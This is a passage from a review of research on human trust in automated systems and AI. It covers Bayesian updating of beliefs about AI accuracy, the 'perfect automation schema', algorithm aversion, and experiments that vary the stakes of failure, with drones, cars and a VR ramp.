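The later estimates also show how people apply their experience of a machine to a new task. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a prior about 3 points higher at the start of the next. A simpler analysis, which made less allowance for stable differences between people, gave a figure of 4.3 points. At the first rate, someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 85 per cent of the time would begin the next task about 12 points more optimistic than someone who had finished a task believing it was right 45 per cent of the time.

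Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. The participants were dealing with a single system, and a company that can build a good trip planner may well be able to build a decent grammar checker. A sensible person who thinks that abilities tend to go together would carry some trust over from one task to the next. This misled the participants here because each of them met each level of accuracy only once. An AI that had just scored 90 per cent was therefore bound to do worse on the next task, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

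It is harder to establish that experience with the AI caused the later priors to shift. Some of the link between one task and the next may only reflect that optimistic people give high numbers throughout. But the order of the tasks was random, and when the researchers left people's stated beliefs out of the analysis, the accuracy participants had experienced in the previous task predicted their next prior. With the stated beliefs included, accuracy added nothing to the prediction. This is what one would expect if seeing the AI perform changes a person's opinion of it, and the person brings that opinion to the next task. Because grammar was always the task with the worst accuracy, the type of task may still account for some of the effect.

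#### How firmly people hold the first estimate

Biswas and colleagues also asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The answers show how firmly someone holds an estimate. The researchers modeled a prior belief as a stock of imaginary past trials, with α successes and β failures, so the person's estimate is α/n, where n = α + β. One more success changes the estimate to (α + 1)/(n + 1), and one more failure changes it to α/(n + 1), so the gap between the two imagined beliefs is 1/(n + 1).

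Suppose someone puts the AI's chance of answering correctly at 80 per cent, and says this would rise to 82 after a correct answer and fall to 72 after a wrong one. The gap between 82 and 72 is 10 points, or 0.1, so n is 9, and this person holds the estimate as firmly as if they had already watched the AI answer nine questions. Someone whose estimate would rise from 80 to 90 after a correct answer and fall to 40 after a wrong one has a gap of 50 points and an n of 1, so they are close to guessing.

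Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives how far the person should move after each round. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They moved 0.52 of the prescribed step (standard error 0.06) in the strictest analysis, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules for which answers to include. The person with an n of 9 who saw a wrong answer should have gone from 80 to 72, but a typical participant in that position would have stopped at around 76.

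When people update slowly, their starting level of trust matters for longer. Under Bayes' rule, two people who start at 80 and 60, each with an n of 9, should be about 9.5 points apart after watching the same ten rounds. If both move only 0.52 times as far as the rule prescribes, they end up about 14.5 points apart. These figures assume immediate and unambiguous feedback, and people who rarely find out whether the machine was right would presumably converge even more slowly.

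The result is hard to reconcile with the students at Fort Sill, who turned against reliable aids after seeing errors. This may be partly because of what the researchers measured. A person can lower a probability estimate by four points and still feel let down, and a trust rating may reflect the disappointment more than the estimate. People may also have forgiven mistakes in the grammar task because it looked hard, whereas an aid looks foolish when it misses a soldier the student can plainly see.

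#### From belief to the choice

Beliefs about the AI predicted whether people let it answer. When belief was 10 points higher, the odds of handing over the decision were roughly 17 to 20 per cent higher. People who were more confident in themselves handed over less often. When Biswas and colleagues analysed both measures together, belief in the AI had a coefficient of 1.92 and self-confidence one of −1.54, with standard errors of a little over 0.3. The coefficients are nearly equal and opposite, which is roughly what theory predicts when either party can fail and the failures are equally bad, since a person should then care only about the difference between the machine's chance of success and their own.

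The researchers found no significant effect of self-confidence on the first decision in a task, which participants made on pre-task confidence alone. The estimate was −0.23 with a standard error of 0.62, which is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in later rounds.

### The perfect automation schema

Many researchers explain favourable first impressions by a "perfect automation schema", the idea that people expect machines to be almost faultless. The schema predicts that newcomers will trust a machine more than a person in the same role, because they know that people make mistakes. It also predicts that they will lose more trust in the machine than in the person after a failure, because they expected only the machine to be almost faultless. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* restates the idea for recent technology and suggests that many people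 trusted ChatGPT's output immediately, before they learned that it could invent references, perhaps because they stood to gain so much from using it.

That example concerns people who already had the output in front of them. Fluent prose is a kind of performance, so they may have trusted the machine because of what they read rather than any belief about machines in general. Eagerness to benefit also differs from assuming that machines don't fail, because only eagerness should make people trust a machine more when it offers them more.

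Three experiments in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested both predictions and confirmed neither. The experiments had 281, 268 and 274 participants, who made decisions about loans, X-ray scans or containers in a simulated chemical plant. They received recommendations that the researchers attributed to a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system. In each experiment, half the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation and the rest saw only correct ones. All participants then rated their trust.

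| Average trust rating in Rieger and colleagues | Human expert | AI | Decision support system | Variation due to type of adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 4.7% |
| X-ray assessment | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 11.7% |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 6.3% |

Participants trusted the human expert most in every experiment, and their trust in the AI and the conventional system never differed reliably. An error lowered trust significantly in the X-ray and chemical plant experiments, but it did not lower trust in the machines more than trust in the human. Participants also underestimated their advisers' accuracy. On average, they put the X-ray adviser's reliability at 77 per cent, although it had been right either 90 per cent of the time or every time. Rieger and colleagues therefore propose an "imperfect automation schema".

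People rated their trust after the interaction, so the ratings do not strictly measure prior trust. But the researchers varied only the description of the adviser and kept its record the same, so the difference in trust must come from ideas that people already had about experts and machines. Those ideas may have affected people's first impression of the adviser or how they interpreted its recommendations. A rating taken before the first recommendation would have separated these two effects.

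In the loan experiment, participants said they trusted the AI less than the human expert, even though they thought it was just as reliable and followed its recommendations just as closely. They also considered the human far more responsible for the advice (a rating of 5.08, against 3.66 for the AI). Perhaps some of them took trust to mean that someone would answer for a mistake.

The preference reversed when the researchers asked participants to imagine being judged themselves. People were more willing to have their own loan application assessed by an AI alone than by a human alone (3.68 against 2.79). Rieger and colleagues suggest that people facing a judgement care most about impartiality and consider machines less biased than humans.

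The human advisers' level of expertise seems to explain much of the conflict with older studies. According to Rieger and colleagues, the human advisers in the earlier experiments were not experts, and a machine may well seem impressive compared with an amateur. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* with another simulated X-ray task. They described the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice, and changed its performance from perfect to imperfect and back. Trust and perceived reliability were highest for the expert, lower for the AI and lowest for the novice. Again, people forgave the AI's failures as readily as the humans'.

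People also start with less trust in machines than in humans for some decisions about employees. Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, compared automated, human and combined decision support for selecting staff and awarding bonuses, in two experiments with 170 and 154 participants. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but they trusted a combination of human and machine about as much as a human alone. Some participants saw a shortlist made up mostly of men, a possible sign of unfair bias, and reacted in much the same way whoever had drawn it up.

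People who prefer one adviser to another may still not listen to either. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants made too little use of both.

The experiments do not show that people generally believe machines are perfect. Newcomers often start with a good opinion of a machine, as the students at Fort Sill did, but how they rate it against a person depends on who that person is and what the job is. There is even less support for the claim that people punish a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, because Rieger and colleagues looked for this effect in four experiments and did not find it.

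#### Differences between the tasks

The 2022 experiments also provide indirect evidence about the cost of failure. Average trust across all advisers was 79.7 for loans, 72.7 for X-rays and 70.9 for the chemical plant. Rieger and colleagues think situational risk is a likely reason, since people regard financial matters as less risky than health or public safety. An error also reduced trust more in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks than in the loan task.

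The comparison is a poor test of that explanation because the loan task involved reading about applicants, while the other two involved judging images, which participants may have found harder. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people judged the advisers' reliability by how difficult the task felt. Estimated reliability followed the same order as trust, at 84.7, 77.0 and 74.6 per cent, so people in the riskier settings thought the advisers were wrong more often, rather than merely demanding more of them. Either fear of the consequences or the difficulty of the images could have lowered these estimates.

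### Anxiety on meeting a robot

People's propensity to trust may affect their view of a particular machine through how they feel when they meet it. *More Than a Feeling* describes a laboratory experiment in which a humanoid household robot approached each participant twice. Participants reported how anxious they felt, how much they trusted the robot and how close they were comfortable letting it come. The analysis supported a chain in which a higher propensity to trust automation goes with less anxiety, and less anxiety goes with more initial trust in the robot.

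The reasoning behind this chain is that people use their feelings as information. Someone facing an unfamiliar robot knows little about it, so they take their own tension as a sign that it can't be trusted. Watching the robot gives them better evidence, so they should then rely less on the feeling. *More Than a Feeling* cites earlier research in which emotion mattered most while trust was forming and gave way to evidence about performance after repeated interaction.

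Distrust could also cause the anxiety, since a person who doubts that a robot will stop in time has reason to be anxious as it rolls towards them. Statistical analysis of the three measured quantities can't show which causes the other, because the researchers did not control how anxious anyone was. Making the robot faster or larger to raise anxiety would not help, since either change would also give people reason to expect an accident. A better experiment would make some participants anxious about something unrelated, such as a speech they had to give later, and test whether they trusted the robot less.

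People are presumably more afraid of a machine that can do more harm, so a higher cost of failure could lower their prior trust. The experiment does not test this, because everyone met the same robot in the same setting.

Attitudes to robots are less clearly linked to trust than attitudes to automation in general. *More Than a Feeling* describes one study that found no association between people's implicit attitudes and the trust they developed while using a robot, and others in which people with negative attitudes trusted robots less. Researchers infer implicit attitudes instead of asking people about them, so these studies may not have measured the same thing.

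### Other machines, brands and introductions

Almost everyone who encounters a new AI system now has some experience of similar ones. The participants in the three-task experiment were adults with internet access in the mid-2020s, so other chatbots probably influenced their estimates before the first task. Researchers can test this influence experimentally, unlike that of disposition, because they can control what a person sees one machine do before introducing another. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues (2024) in which people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one had performed badly. They also describe a 2025 study by Manoli and colleagues, in which participants who watched one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general. Participants who watched a human behave the same way generalised their distrust less.

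A newcomer's initial trust in a product can therefore fall because another company's product failed. It is less clear that another product's success raises trust as easily. In the three-task experiment, good and bad impressions both carried over, but the participants knew they were still using the same assistant.

People without experience of a machine can rely on what they have heard about it, which the maker's name conveniently summarizes. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* is about this influence on trust in fully automated cars. A researcher can measure the effect of the name by showing everyone the same description of a car and varying the brand at random. But the researcher can't randomly assign how much people already trust the company. That trust may be related to age, income or a liking for technology, any of which could also affect their trust in the car.

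Researchers can control introductory information more fully. *Initial Trustworthiness Perceptions of a Drone System* randomly assigned 163 people to watch one of four videos about a hypothetical drone system. One video gave a basic description, and the others added information about how well the system performed, how it worked, or both. Nobody had seen the drones fly, so a difference between the groups' ratings could come only from the videos. The researchers also asked how much participants trusted the law enforcement agency behind the system, which is sensible because people may judge a police drone largely by their opinion of the police.

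Some introductions to a machine change several things at once. *AI-assisted airport luggage screening*, an entry in an online library of trust experiments, describes a study of an AI tool for classifying X-ray images. One group learned nothing about the tool. The other learned how the developers had built it and what it did, but also that it was new and had not yet established its credibility. The explanation might raise trust and the warning might lower it, so similar ratings from the two groups could mean that the effects cancelled out.

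Explaining why a machine makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students why the decision aid might make mistakes, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The explanation gave them a reason to treat an error as a known quirk without improving the aid's ability to find soldiers.

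## Experiments that vary the cost before the machine has been seen to work

Researchers can separate how the stakes affect people's choices from how they affect their beliefs by telling everyone how often a machine succeeds and changing only the stakes. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany to imagine running a business that provides a service through either an algorithm or human experts. They told every student that the algorithm succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent.

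Each student considered one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or experts would perform it. Three of the services could do serious harm if they went wrong: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing files in criminal cases. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather. Students drew a card to find out whether the service had succeeded and received €4 if it had, whichever service it was. The chance of success was 70% with the algorithm and 60% with the experts, so choosing the experts cost a student 40 cents on average.

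For the serious services, 50.7 per cent of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8 per cent for the other services (p = .014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to think harder about an important decision and so pay attention to the odds. They call the result a "tragedy" because people turned down the better option most often where a failure would do the most damage.

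The reliance threshold doesn't explain this, because it rises with the cost of failure only when there is a safe alternative, and here the experts failed more often than the algorithm. Loss aversion doesn't explain it either, since someone who hates failure should prefer the option that fails less often. And because the students knew the odds and could see the cards, they had no good reason to expect more money from the experts. Stating the success rates is useful because, if the students believed them, the stakes must have affected their choice in some way other than by changing their estimate of how often each option succeeds.

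But the cards determined only the students' pay. A student could accept that seven cards in ten would win and still doubt that a program reads scans better than doctors. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may not have matched what people expected, particularly for self-driving cars, and they did not ask the students for their own estimates. A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. If a student imagined that the program would miss large tumours while doctors missed only small ones, choosing the doctors could be reasonable despite their lower success rate.

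### Changing the stakes without changing the task

The six services differ in more than their stakes. Judging a criminal case is more of a moral matter than forecasting rain, and people are used to computers forecasting the weather. To see which difference mattered, Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Dividing them by seriousness gave the clearest difference between the groups. Dividing them by how widely people already use algorithms for the task came close (p = .056), and dividing them by how familiar the task is gave almost no difference.

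This comparison is less informative than it looks because the divisions overlap heavily. Each of the other nine differs from the division by seriousness only in swapping one serious service for one trivial one. With only 22 to 25 students considering each service, the experiment can't show which property of the services changed their choices.

The researchers also compared students' choices with their ratings of how serious the situation was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with a probability of choosing the algorithm that was 3.9 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.5 to 7.3). Students rated the MRI scans at 9.42 on average and the weather forecasts at 5.52, so a high rating often just means that the student was thinking about medicine. The researchers argue that the result holds regardless of the scenario, but to show this they would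 need to compare students who considered the same service and disagreed about how serious it was.

In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) gave 150 students the same task but varied the stakes. The students imagined working in the management of a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. In the scenario, a respected management consultant got 60 out of 100 such decisions right, and a specialised computer program got 70. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect turnover and profit. The other half read that a good decision would significantly improve both, while a bad one would damage them dramatically and might put the company out of business. Students in both groups earned €1 if the decision turned out well.

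The share of students who chose the consultant was 17.3 per cent when little was at stake and 30.7 per cent when the company's survival was at stake. The difference just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .056), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 27 percentage points.

The effect was much larger among the 99 business students, whose preference for the consultant rose from 11.5 to 36.2 per cent (p = .008). Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may be more familiar with such decisions. The same figures imply that preference for the consultant fell among the other 51 students, from 7 out of 23 at low stakes to 6 out of 28 at high stakes. These groups are too small to show a real reversal, but the difference is a reason not to put much weight on the business students alone.

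This is still the cleanest evidence that the stakes can affect whether people choose a machine they have never seen work. Both versions of the story have the same task, consultant, program and success rates. They differ in the possible gain as well as the possible loss, but that shouldn't matter, because the program is more likely than the consultant to get the gain and avoid the loss.

It is unclear why some students nevertheless switched to the consultant. They may have wanted protection from blame, since a manager who hired a respected consultant can defend that choice to the board if the company collapses. Or they may have been less ready to believe the program's success rate when more depended on it. They may also have felt that a human should make decisions this important, and been willing to pay for that, since it cost only ten cents on average.

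### Stakes and the kind of task

Consumer research points the same way, but it also shows how easily the kind of task can be mistaken for the stakes. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People relied on algorithms more for tasks with minor consequences, tasks they had experience with, and tasks that seemed objective, meaning more dependent on measurable facts than on intuition. The researchers were mainly interested in objectivity.

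One of their experiments compared how often people clicked on advertisements for advice from an algorithm and from a human. For financial advice, 1.6 per cent clicked for the algorithm and 1.8 per cent for the human. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5 and 2.1 per cent. People avoided the algorithm more for dating, which seems to call for intuition, even though bad financial advice can presumably do more harm. If stakes were the main influence, they should have avoided it more for finance.

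Changing only the description of a task can have this effect. Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict the future value of a stock index with the help of an algorithm. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 when the description said that prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when it said that feelings and intuition drive prices. The gap almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among people who had read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions.

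A story that raises the stakes may therefore make people less willing to use a machine for a reason unrelated to the stakes. Deciding whether someone goes to prison is more serious than choosing a recipe, but it also seems to need more human understanding, and that may be the main reason someone prefers a lawyer to a program for the criminal case. This objection applies less to the company story, though a decision that could put a company out of business might still seem to need more judgement than one that hardly affects its profits.

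Filiz and colleagues point out that the work by Castelo and colleagues, like other earlier studies of algorithm aversion, did not make the algorithm recognisably the most reliable option. People who avoided it may have expected it to do worse. Filiz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied how badly an algorithm's error affected someone, for instance by wrongly denying them a job or a loan, and found that the severity made no difference to people's aversion. The algorithm in that experiment had already made a mistake, so the finding concerns how people react to a failure more than the trust they start with.

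### Trust ratings before any use

Experiments that ask people directly how much they trust a machine have less consistent results. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019) reports on a University of Connecticut project that had people imagine working with drones. One of its experiments used four introductory videos but did not vary the stakes, since every video warned that failures could endanger civilians and police officers.

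In that experiment, participants who believed more strongly that safeguards would protect them if something went wrong also rated the drone system as more able, more honest and more benevolent. A safeguard reduces the harm from a failure, but it does not make a drone better at tracking criminals. If people's belief in the safeguards raised their opinion of the drone's ability, then the expected cost of failure affected trust itself. But the safeguards were those of the law enforcement agency behind the drone, and people who think well of an agency will probably think well of its equipment too.

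Another experiment in the project varied the stakes directly. Albayram, Jensen and colleagues asked 296 people to imagine operating or maintaining a drone. One group had to identify enemy targets on a battlefield where there might be civilians, another had to identify suspected illegal immigrants who might be innocent citizens, and a third had to tell whales from seals. All three groups read about the same faults: the system crashed unpredictably and took two minutes to restart, sometimes froze for ten seconds, dropped video frames, and had a hardware failure about once every six months.

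The researchers expected people to trust the drone less when lives were at stake. They found no significant difference in the trust people expected to feel. Participants did give more thought to several of the faults:

| Average concern about the drone's faults (scale of 1 to 7) | Battlefield | Border | Whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication errors | 5.46 | 5.42 | 4.76 |
| Slow response | 5.06 | 4.40 | 4.16 |
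| Hardware failures | 3.72 | 3.13 | 2.98 |

The same participants expected to feel more nervous and less happy in the battlefield scenario than in the others. Higher stakes therefore led to more worry about faults and more negative emotion, but no detectable loss of trust. We would expect this if people can fear the consequences of a failure without thinking the machine more likely to fail.

This reading may be wrong. The researchers measured trust with a single rating, and with about a hundred people at each level of risk they could easily have missed a small effect. The questions about faults also changed with the scenario. In the battlefield version, the researchers asked if a slow response would make participants think about whether innocent civilians were among the targets, while in the whale version they asked the same about seals. People may well think harder about civilians than about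 seals whatever the drone does. The scenarios also brought in opinions about war and immigration, which could have raised or lowered trust.

Participants' comments show that they interpreted the importance of a fault differently. Some gave hardware failures a low priority because they were rare. Others considered them extremely important because a drone with broken hardware can't do anything. An average of their ratings therefore mixes judgements of probability and severity, even though everyone received the same descriptions of the faults.

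#### Automated driving

Experiments on automated cars have found lower trust in riskier conditions. *No Risk No Trust*, by Li, Holthausen, Stuck and Walker, reports two experiments. The first used nine driving scenarios to find out what makes a situation seem risky. Participants judged the risk by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. The second varied the risk of the situation and what participants read about the automation's reliability. Participants trusted the automation most, and thought it least risky to rely on, when they had read that it was highly reliable and when the driving situation posed little risk.

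Participants also considered the automation more reliable in low-risk situations, but unusual traffic makes driving harder as well as riskier. A passenger who sees a car swerving ahead has good reason to think the automation is more likely to make a mistake, however bad the resulting crash would be. Unless participants gave their ratings before driving through the situations, the way the car handled the traffic could also have affected those ratings. A better test of cost would keep the traffic identical and change only what lies beside the road, such as a flat field or a steep drop.

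*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* comes closer to the right timing, because the researchers measured trust in an automated vehicle before and after giving people information about risk. The high-risk group ended up trusting the vehicle less than the low-risk group (p < .001) or the control group (p = .017) did. This would be an effect of cost only if the information was about how bad crashes are, not how often they happen.

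*The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a George Mason University dissertation, found mixed support for the idea that trust in an autonomous teammate falls as risk rises. It found clearer evidence that trust fell after people experienced failures of the automation during training. This difference fits the drone results, because a machine's failures are plainly relevant to how well it works, while the seriousness of its task may not be.

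### Advice from AI systems

Recent experiments on AI advice have mostly tested other effects of stakes. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice that involves AI, tested whether the stakes changed what people's trust depended on, such as their concerns about safety and their appraisal of the message. It found no significant change for trust (p = .104) or for intended reliance (p = .737). The trust result was closer to significance than its p-value suggests, because the test statistic alone would give a p-value of about .04. The researchers presumably corrected it for the number of tests they ran.

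Even a firm finding that the stakes don't change how people judge advice would not show whether they change how much people trust it. Someone could trust an AI's advice about their pension much less than its advice about a small purchase, while judging both by how sound the message seemed. Participants could also see the advice they were judging, which gave them more information than a newcomer has. Their general trust in AI had a standardised association of .202 with their trust in the advice, but only .046 once the analysis took account of how they evaluated the advice. General trust may therefore affect trust in the advice mainly by influencing how people evaluate it.

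*Raising the Stakes* (2025) predicts that people will trust an AI less when more is at stake because they will examine its answers more critically and notice its errors. They can do this only after the AI has given some answers.

### Imagined losses

Most of these experiments use hypothetical losses, which lets researchers study situations they couldn't ethically create, such as a drone putting civilians in danger. A written story can also keep the machine exactly the same while the consequences change. If people answer differently after reading two versions that differ only in the stakes, something about the stakes must have affected their answers. Stories also suit the study of prior trust because there is no real machine whose performance participants could learn from.

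It is less clear that they would behave that way in real life. Khan and Buck's report discusses the "hot/cold empathy gap", the tendency of people in one emotional state to misjudge how they would feel or act in another. A volunteer calmly filling in a survey at home may underestimate how frightened they would be controlling a drone over a battlefield. Real fear might make them refuse the automation, or, if they were also overloaded, they might gladly hand over control, and we can't tell which from an answer they gave while calm.

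People also struggle to imagine stakes as low as the researchers intend. The students who considered recipes for meal boxes rated the seriousness of the situation at 7.87 out of 10 on average, although the researchers had chosen recipes as a trivial case. Albayram and colleagues suggest that some people looking for whales may have seen the task as very risky because they could lose their job over a failure. Each participant saw only one scenario, so they couldn't compare high stakes with low. The difference probably seemed smaller to them than the researchers intended, so a weak effect or none at all is not good evidence that the stakes don't matter.

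The machine is also imaginary, and people may picture a different one at each level of risk. If they assume that a military drone is better tested than one for finding whales, that assumption could hide a loss of trust caused by fear. Albayram and colleagues limited this problem by listing the same faults for every drone, but they think that people may still have pictured the system differently, which may have obscured differences in trust.

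Money could make the stakes real, but in both experiments at Ostfalia the students earned the same amount for a success in every scenario and lost nothing for a failure. Filiz and colleagues doubt that paying €8 instead of €4 would matter much to students who see only one scenario. They may be right about such small gains, but losses could matter more. Researchers could give each student €20 at the start and take away either €1 or the whole sum if the chosen adviser fails.

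An even simpler experiment would add a question to the company story. Researchers could leave out the stated success rates and ask each student, before the choice, how many decisions out of 100 the program and the consultant would each get right. Comparing these estimates with the choices would help show whether the stakes changed students' opinion of the program or only their willingness to use it.

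## Experiments that vary the cost while people use the machine

In experiments where people use a machine, its failures can have real consequences for them, such as lost money or free time, and they can check its work before acting on it. But they also see how well it performs, so their trust soon stops being prior trust. These experiments are therefore better evidence about reliance than about the attitude people start with.

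Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) varied the cost of an error and the cost of verification separately. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with a decision aid that sometimes gave the wrong answer. Reliance meant agreeing with the aid without doing the task by hand. People relied on the aid less as the cost of errors rose, as expected if they weighed that cost against the cost of checking.

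The abstract also reports that people relied on the aid more when verification cost less. This is puzzling, because people have little reason to accept an answer unchecked when checking it costs almost nothing. Either the abstract states the direction backwards, or the participants were responding to something other than the balance of costs.

Participants also tended to rely on the aid less than they should have, which could be due to loss aversion or a poor opinion of the aid. The older adults adjusted their behaviour less than the younger ones did, perhaps because they found it harder to keep track of the changing costs. An experiment could therefore find no effect of cost because participants didn't notice the change, rather than because they didn't care about it.

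### A fall from 70 metres

Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023) wanted participants to feel that a mistake could hurt them, so they used virtual reality. Each participant played a technician on another planet who travelled along a transmitter mast in a small capsule. The technician's job was to reset "information clouds" that had frozen inside the mast. To reach a cloud, the participant had to walk across a ramp, taking real steps in the laboratory. Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp unless the technician coated it with the right alloy. An unprotected ramp began to crack, and anyone who did not get back to the capsule in time fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

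The ramp was half a metre up in some blocks of trials and 70 metres up in others. The greater height would make a fall worse, but it does not make the atmosphere harder to diagnose. The experiment therefore avoids the problem with the wine glass, which is both more valuable than a bottle and easier to drop.

Everyone had an automated aid that never made a mistake, but the researchers told participants only that it was very reliable and that, for their own safety, they should always verify its diagnosis. For 31 people, the aid showed whether something was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic, which narrowed six possible conditions to three. These participants had to take at least two readings themselves to finish the diagnosis. For the other 34, the aid displayed the exact condition and the liquids to mix, so they could skip the readings if they trusted it.

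All 65 people worked at both half a metre and 70 metres, in eight alternating blocks of four trials. They rated the walk across the ramp as much riskier at 70 metres. People whose aid gave a complete diagnosis also checked more of the readings at that height, while the others checked about the same amount at both. Those with complete diagnoses checked less as the experiment went on, but the decline was much smaller at 70 metres. The extra checking added little time to their trials, which averaged 42.6 seconds at 70 metres and 38.7 seconds at half a metre.

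Ratings of trust did not differ between the two heights, either on a standard questionnaire or on a single scale from 0 to 100 per cent. So a more serious failure changed how carefully people checked the aid without detectably changing their opinion of it, as the threshold account predicts. In the comparison between the two aids, people with complete diagnoses initially trusted their aid less than the others trusted theirs, yet they checked less. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest that these participants saw themselves as supervisors whose job was to question the machine.

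The ratings came too late to measure prior trust. Before the first rating, each participant had done three practice trials and a block of four trials with the aid, which had been right every time. The same people then rated the same aid at the other height, and someone who has just seen it work at half a metre has little reason to think it will work less well at 70 metres. Height might have affected the trust of people who had never used the aid, but this experiment could not detect that.

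The researchers also excluded three people who never checked a reading. Height had no effect on those people's checking, so excluding them makes the average effect look slightly larger than it was. Because the aid never failed, the experiment cannot show whether the extra checking would have caught errors.

Danger may also lose its effect with time. Participants felt less at risk by the end of the session, especially at 70 metres. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect operators who work with a hazard every day to get used to it and become less careful about checking.

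### Stories about danger

A researcher can raise the stakes more easily by changing the story around a task. Perkins and colleagues (2010) had people plan routes with automated support and varied the driving hazards in the story. People relied on the automation less when the route was more hazardous. Lyons and Stokes (2012) seem to have found the opposite in a military navigation task, where 40 people received advice from both an automated tool and a human. Participants relied more on the tool when the risk of an attack was higher. Hoff and Bashir took this as evidence that people generally lean towards automation in risky situations.

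That conclusion goes too far, because the human adviser proposed routes without giving reasons, and in the high-risk condition those routes always contradicted the record of earlier attacks. Participants who sided with the tool may have been following the only evidence available. The story also varied how likely an attack was, not how much damage it would do.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) used the same kind of task again with 126 students, who had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map showed where bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active, which suggested that one route was safest. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route, using information that was not on the map. The students chose a route and then rated their trust in each source, the workload, and how risky the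 situation had felt.

Students who felt more at risk trusted the officer more (standardised association .23, p = .004). Perceived risk had no significant association with trust in the map. Pearson and colleagues present this as a conflict with Lyons and Stokes, but Lyons and Stokes recorded whose advice people followed and did not measure trust. Someone could trust the officer and still choose the route with the fewest bombs.

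Pearson and colleagues also did not vary the risk. Every student had the same convoy and the same map, so those who reported more risk may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their trust in the officer. Students gave their ratings after choosing a route, and those who had chosen the officer's route had a motive to think well of him. A map with bomb sites marked on it is barely automation, so the lack of an association may not apply to a machine that makes its own recommendations.

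### Lost time

Chancey and colleagues (2017) warned one group of participants that if they performed poorly, the experiment would go on for longer without extra pay, and gave another group no such warning. They also varied how reliable the automation was and which kind of error it tended to make. In the warned group, these differences affected people's compliance with the automation by way of their trust in it. Trust did not play this role in the other group.

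Two experiments that did not vary risk are consistent with this result. Bustamante (2009) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) both found that less reliable automation changed what people did, but neither found that trust mediated the change. One explanation is that people with nothing to lose will go along with a machine they distrust because agreeing is less work than checking. When mistakes have consequences, they have a reason to act on their doubts.

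If this is right, the cost of failure affects both how much people rely on the machine and how much their trust in it matters. Two people with different opinions of a machine might treat it the same way in a harmless exercise but very differently in a dangerous job. Hoff and Bashir's model allows for this. The evidence is still weak, because a connection can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when it is about equally strong in both.

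Sato and colleagues (2020) used a similar threat. Forty people had to keep a moving target under control while monitoring a system for faults, with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers told half of them that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. The threat had no overall effect on trust, but when the tracking task was hard, people under threat trusted the aid more than the others did.

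A threat of this kind depends on performance across the whole session, which may explain the result. Participants could fail at tracking as well as at monitoring. When tracking was hard, leaving the monitoring to the aid let them concentrate on tracking, so a higher penalty gave them a reason to use the aid more. They may then have rated it more highly because they needed it. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the effect was small and each group had only twenty people.

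### Lost money

Researchers can use money to set the exact cost of each mistake. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 American adults to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's prediction, and then kept or changed their answer. Each person worked under three payment schemes. One paid 50 cents for each correct answer. Another also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. The third paid 50 cents for a correct answer only if the participant gave it within 30 seconds.

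The possible loss made people spend 40 per cent longer on their initial answer and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's prediction. But their final answers were about as accurate as before, and the effects on reliance were small and inconsistent. Among people who saw either no explanation of the AI's prediction or one written by ChatGPT, the possible loss made those who had started with the right answer somewhat less likely to stick to it when the AI was wrong. This did not happen among people who saw the review with important words highlighted, and they became better at accepting correct advice.

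The task left little room for the penalty to have an effect. People typically get about 55 per cent of these reviews right, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Relying on one's own judgement instead of the AI's would therefore gain about 2.5 cents per review without the penalty and 6.5 cents with it. Participants also received no feedback after two practice reviews, so they had no good way of finding out which source was better, and taking longer to choose would not necessarily have helped them choose better.

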